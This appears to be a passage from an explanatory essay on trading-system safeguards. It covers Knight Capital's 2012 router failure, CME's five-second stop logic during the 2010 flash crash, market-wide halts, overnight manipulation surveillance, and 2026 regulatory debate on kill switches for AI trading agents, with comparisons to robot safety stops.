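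The EU's markets regulator added non-binding guidance in February 2026. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm after any change to its kill-switch logic or alert triggers. Under the briefing, a firm that relies on an outside supplier should also be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. This will matter more if firms trade with large models that run on another company's servers. Such a firm can suspend trading by blocking the model's orders on its own computers.

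### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

Knight's router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares as they traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

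In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors' orders. The code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled.

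In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares. Knight had accidentally bought $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold short $3.15 billion in others, which means it sold shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

From about 8:01, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. A language model that took ten seconds per e-mail could have read all 97 in about 16 minutes, and might have flagged as odd that a function retired nine years earlier was appearing in error messages days after an installation. The problem is easier to recognize in hindsight, since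 a large firm's computers produce many harmless messages. A second technician checking the installation could also have prevented the accident, according to the SEC.

People noticed the problem soon after the opening. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an unfilled order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

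Knight spent most of the 45 minutes trying to fix the router while it was still trading. The firm had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural step when trouble follows an installation. This made things worse because those servers then started running Power Peg too. A large model asked to find the fault might well have suggested the same step. Staff could have disconnected the router without a diagnosis, knowing only that it was buying and selling far too much.

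If Knight's unwanted positions and losses grew evenly over 45 minutes, each second of delay added roughly $2.5 million to the positions and $170,000 to the losses.

| Point at which the router stops | Time | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account reaches its $2 million limit | 0.8 s | $2m | $0.1m |
| An alert at the EU deadline stops it automatically | 5 s | $12m | $0.9m |
| A large model reviews that alert for 4.3 s first | 9.3 s | $23m | $1.6m |
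| A person decides quickly | 5 min | $740m | $51m |
| What happened | 45 min | $6.65bn | $460m |

The estimated losses for the early stops are probably too high, because the faulty code spread to more servers during the incident and a small position is cheaper to unwind than a large one. Even on these estimates, waiting the 4.3 s that the robot monitor Guardian takes to reach a reasoned verdict would have cost Knight only about $0.7 million. A large model would have been fast enough to help here, provided it had the power to disconnect the router.

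A much simpler check would also have worked. The SEC faults Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. For each parent order, the test is

shares traded so far ≤ shares ordered

Another part of Knight's system registered that the orders had been filled, but it didn't send this information to the router. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns that stopped some strategies when their losses exceeded a limit. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

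### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

During the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a program at an exchange both detected the problem and halted trading. A joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, the futures regulator, later traced the crash to a trading program, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The fall was especially steep in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index traded on the Chicago exchange CME. CME's executive chairman, Terrence Duffy, gave the company's account to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010).

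The E-mini began the hour at about 1,142 points. At 1:45:27 p.m. in Chicago, it was just under 1,070, and a wave of selling then took it to 1,062. That triggered a stop order, an instruction to sell once the price has fallen to a chosen level. Selling the order's 150 contracts pushed the price down to 1,060.25, which triggered more stop orders. At 1,059, the price triggered another stop order for 150 contracts, which took it to 1,056. There were more stop orders at lower prices. The price had fallen by 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second.

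CME's stop logic is meant to interrupt such chains. It calculates the price at which the next stop orders would trade. If that price is beyond a preset threshold, which was 6 points for the E-mini, the exchange stops matching orders for five seconds. Traders can still cancel or change orders and enter new ones, except market orders, which accept any price. Like a robot's safety filter, stop logic checks the effect of the next step before allowing it.

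Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price rose to 1,097 within three minutes. An alert that took the full five seconds allowed by the EU rule would have reached a trader as the pause was ending. The stop logic could act much sooner because it only had to compare two prices, without determining who was selling or why.

It is less certain that the pause caused the recovery. Duffy believes it helped, but CME had an interest in defending its own system. A large fund that tracks the same index began to rise at about the same moment, although stock exchanges had no comparable pause. The pause in the futures may have steadied the fund too, or the selling may have been running out anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a regulators' advisory committee also concluded that the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news.

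### Halts that cover every exchange

Some individual stocks kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. The NYSE switched shares of the consulting firm Accenture to a slower form of trading at 1:46:10, Chicago time, and 104 seconds later they traded at one cent. Procter & Gamble's shares reached their low 83 seconds after a similar slowdown. Duffy says this happened because orders bypassed the NYSE and went to other exchanges, which had fewer buyers and no similar slowdown. The testimony also cites the manufacturer 3M, but according to its timestamps, 3M's low came almost five minutes before the slowdown, so that example doesn't support the argument.

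The US also had market-wide circuit breakers, introduced after the crash of 1987. In 2010, they were set to halt trading if the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by 10, 20 or 30%, depending partly on the time of day. The Dow fell by just under 10%, at an hour when a halt required a fall of at least 20%, so trading continued. An index can also stay fairly steady while a single stock collapses, just as a robot's average speed can look normal while one finger is crushing something.

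Price limits on individual orders address this more directly. CME rejects orders too far from the current price and automatically attaches a worst acceptable price to market and stop orders. With such a limit, a program set to sell Accenture "at any price" could not have sold it for a cent.

In June 2010, the SEC approved a rule requiring every US exchange to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. A halt of that length gives a large model time to read the news and a person time to consider its conclusion. A five-second pause leaves time for at most one quick model verdict, and hardly enough for a person to read it.

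### Reviewing the day's orders overnight

The search for manipulation has the longest deadline. Article 13 of the EU regulation requires a firm's surveillance software to cover all the firm's orders and be able to replay them. Alerts are due at the start of the next trading day, or at its end if the process includes manual work.

This timetable suits a large model well. The London Stock Exchange closes at 4:30 p.m. and opens at 8 a.m., which leaves 15.5 hours for review. At 4.3 s per case, one copy of the model could review about 13,000 cases overnight. A minute per case may be more realistic, because judging a possible spoofing case means reading a long record of orders and cancellations. At that rate, each copy could still review 930 cases a night.

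The extra time also lets the model consider evidence that didn't exist when the trader sent the first order. A single set of cancelled orders proves little, but the same pattern on 40 days, each time just after a profitable sale, is hard to explain innocently. Overnight review can't prevent the first attempt or the losses it causes other traders, but it can lead to a penalty and may deter the next attempt.

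The regulation requires firms to review their surveillance software every year, including how well it avoids false alarms and missed cases. A large model reviewing alerts from this simpler software could reduce the number of false alarms that reach investigators but, as in any cascade, it can't catch manipulation that the software missed.

### AI agents and the 2026 debate

The use of large models now raises the question of how to stop an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions on its own. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cites evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warns that this could change quickly.

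ESMA's briefing indicates that a firm is trading by algorithm if a model sets an order's price, quantity or timing, even when a person has to approve each order. The alert and kill-switch rules would then apply. If the model only points out an opportunity and a trader then places the order by hand, the firm is not trading by algorithm.

Breeden thinks it is unlikely to be realistic to rely on a person to approve every action by an agent. At one second each, approving Knight's 4 million trades would take a person 46 days without a break. Approving the 212 parent orders at ten seconds each would take only about 35 minutes, but those orders came from real customers and were fine; the fault was in the layer below. Human approval is feasible for goals and strategies, but it still needs automatic limits underneath.

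Breeden also asked whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden raised this as a question to explore through simulations and didn't propose a rule. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the BIS Innovation Hub, a research centre for central banks, to simulate which features make agents follow one another. The concern is that many agents could respond to the same trigger by selling together. Each firm's sales might be within its own limits, so no single firm's monitor would flag them.

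A market-wide kill switch could stop all trading or only trading by AI agents. Halting all trading needs only a price threshold, but it traps investors who urgently need to sell. Stopping only AI agents would require a reliable label on every order they place. If agents were making many of the offers to buy, switching them off during a crash could make prices fall further.

The Bank of England's AI Consortium, whose members come from finance, technology companies and universities, raised a similar worry at its February meeting. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members discussing whether agents could make decisions too quickly for the usual ways of escalating a problem to work. At Knight's average rate of loss, a firm that needed ten minutes to get a manager's permission to stop trading would lose about $100 million. One remedy is to give that permission in advance,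 by letting a program or the most junior person on duty stop trading once losses pass a set amount. Some consortium members suggested predefined circuit breakers for certain high-risk systems.

Members also questioned whether a kill switch might disrupt something essential. They gave the example of a switch that shuts down one system and so blocks payments across the financial system. A standing humanoid robot needs a controlled stop because an abrupt shutdown can likewise cause harm. The equivalent for a payment system might be to refuse new instructions while completing those already under way.

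By the consortium's June meeting, one group had distinguished between fast and slow ways for trouble to spread between firms. According to the Bank of England's minutes, an outage at a shared AI provider could have effects within minutes, while similar errors at many firms might build up slowly and be noticed only when somebody compared the firms. A kill switch is useful in an outage if the firm can carry on without the provider, but no firm would know it had a reason to use one while the errors were building up.

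These minutes record opinions, not Bank of England policy, and contain no measurements. Some members doubted that AI poses new risks compared with ordinary algorithmic trading. Others replied that older algorithms give the same output for the same input, whereas large models may not. Knight's router was entirely predictable software and still traded for 45 minutes, so in 2012 firms already needed much of what they now need for agents.

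### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

An exchange can pause a market for everyone because trades happen only when its computer matches two orders. A robot can't pause its surroundings. It can stop its own motors, but a cup will keep falling, a person will keep walking towards the robot, and oil will keep heating on the stove. Slowing the robot down before a hazard develops provides some of the extra time to respond that a pause would give.

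Market pauses also have limits. On 6 May 2010, the NYSE slowed trading, but it continued elsewhere. Even when every exchange halts trading, news keeps arriving, so the price may jump past the level at which an investor had planned to sell when trading resumes.

Trading losses also build up differently from physical injuries. Knight's losses grew by the second, so stopping the router after 20 minutes would have been far too late but would still have saved perhaps $250 million. A verdict that arrives just after a blade touches a hand is worth very little. A large model that is sometimes slow is therefore easier to justify in trading, where a late verdict can often still prevent much of the loss. The exception is a single order that does all its damage when it fills.

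Trading losses spread more easily than harm from robots. Knight's orders moved the prices of dozens of stocks, so some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones. A robot that drops a pot usually harms only the people in the room. Robots can still fail together if they share software or a remote service, as Waymo's cars did when a power cut made many of them request help at once. If 10,000 household robots received the same faulty update, each owner would see a single accident, and only the manufacturer could notice the pattern and prevent more accidents.
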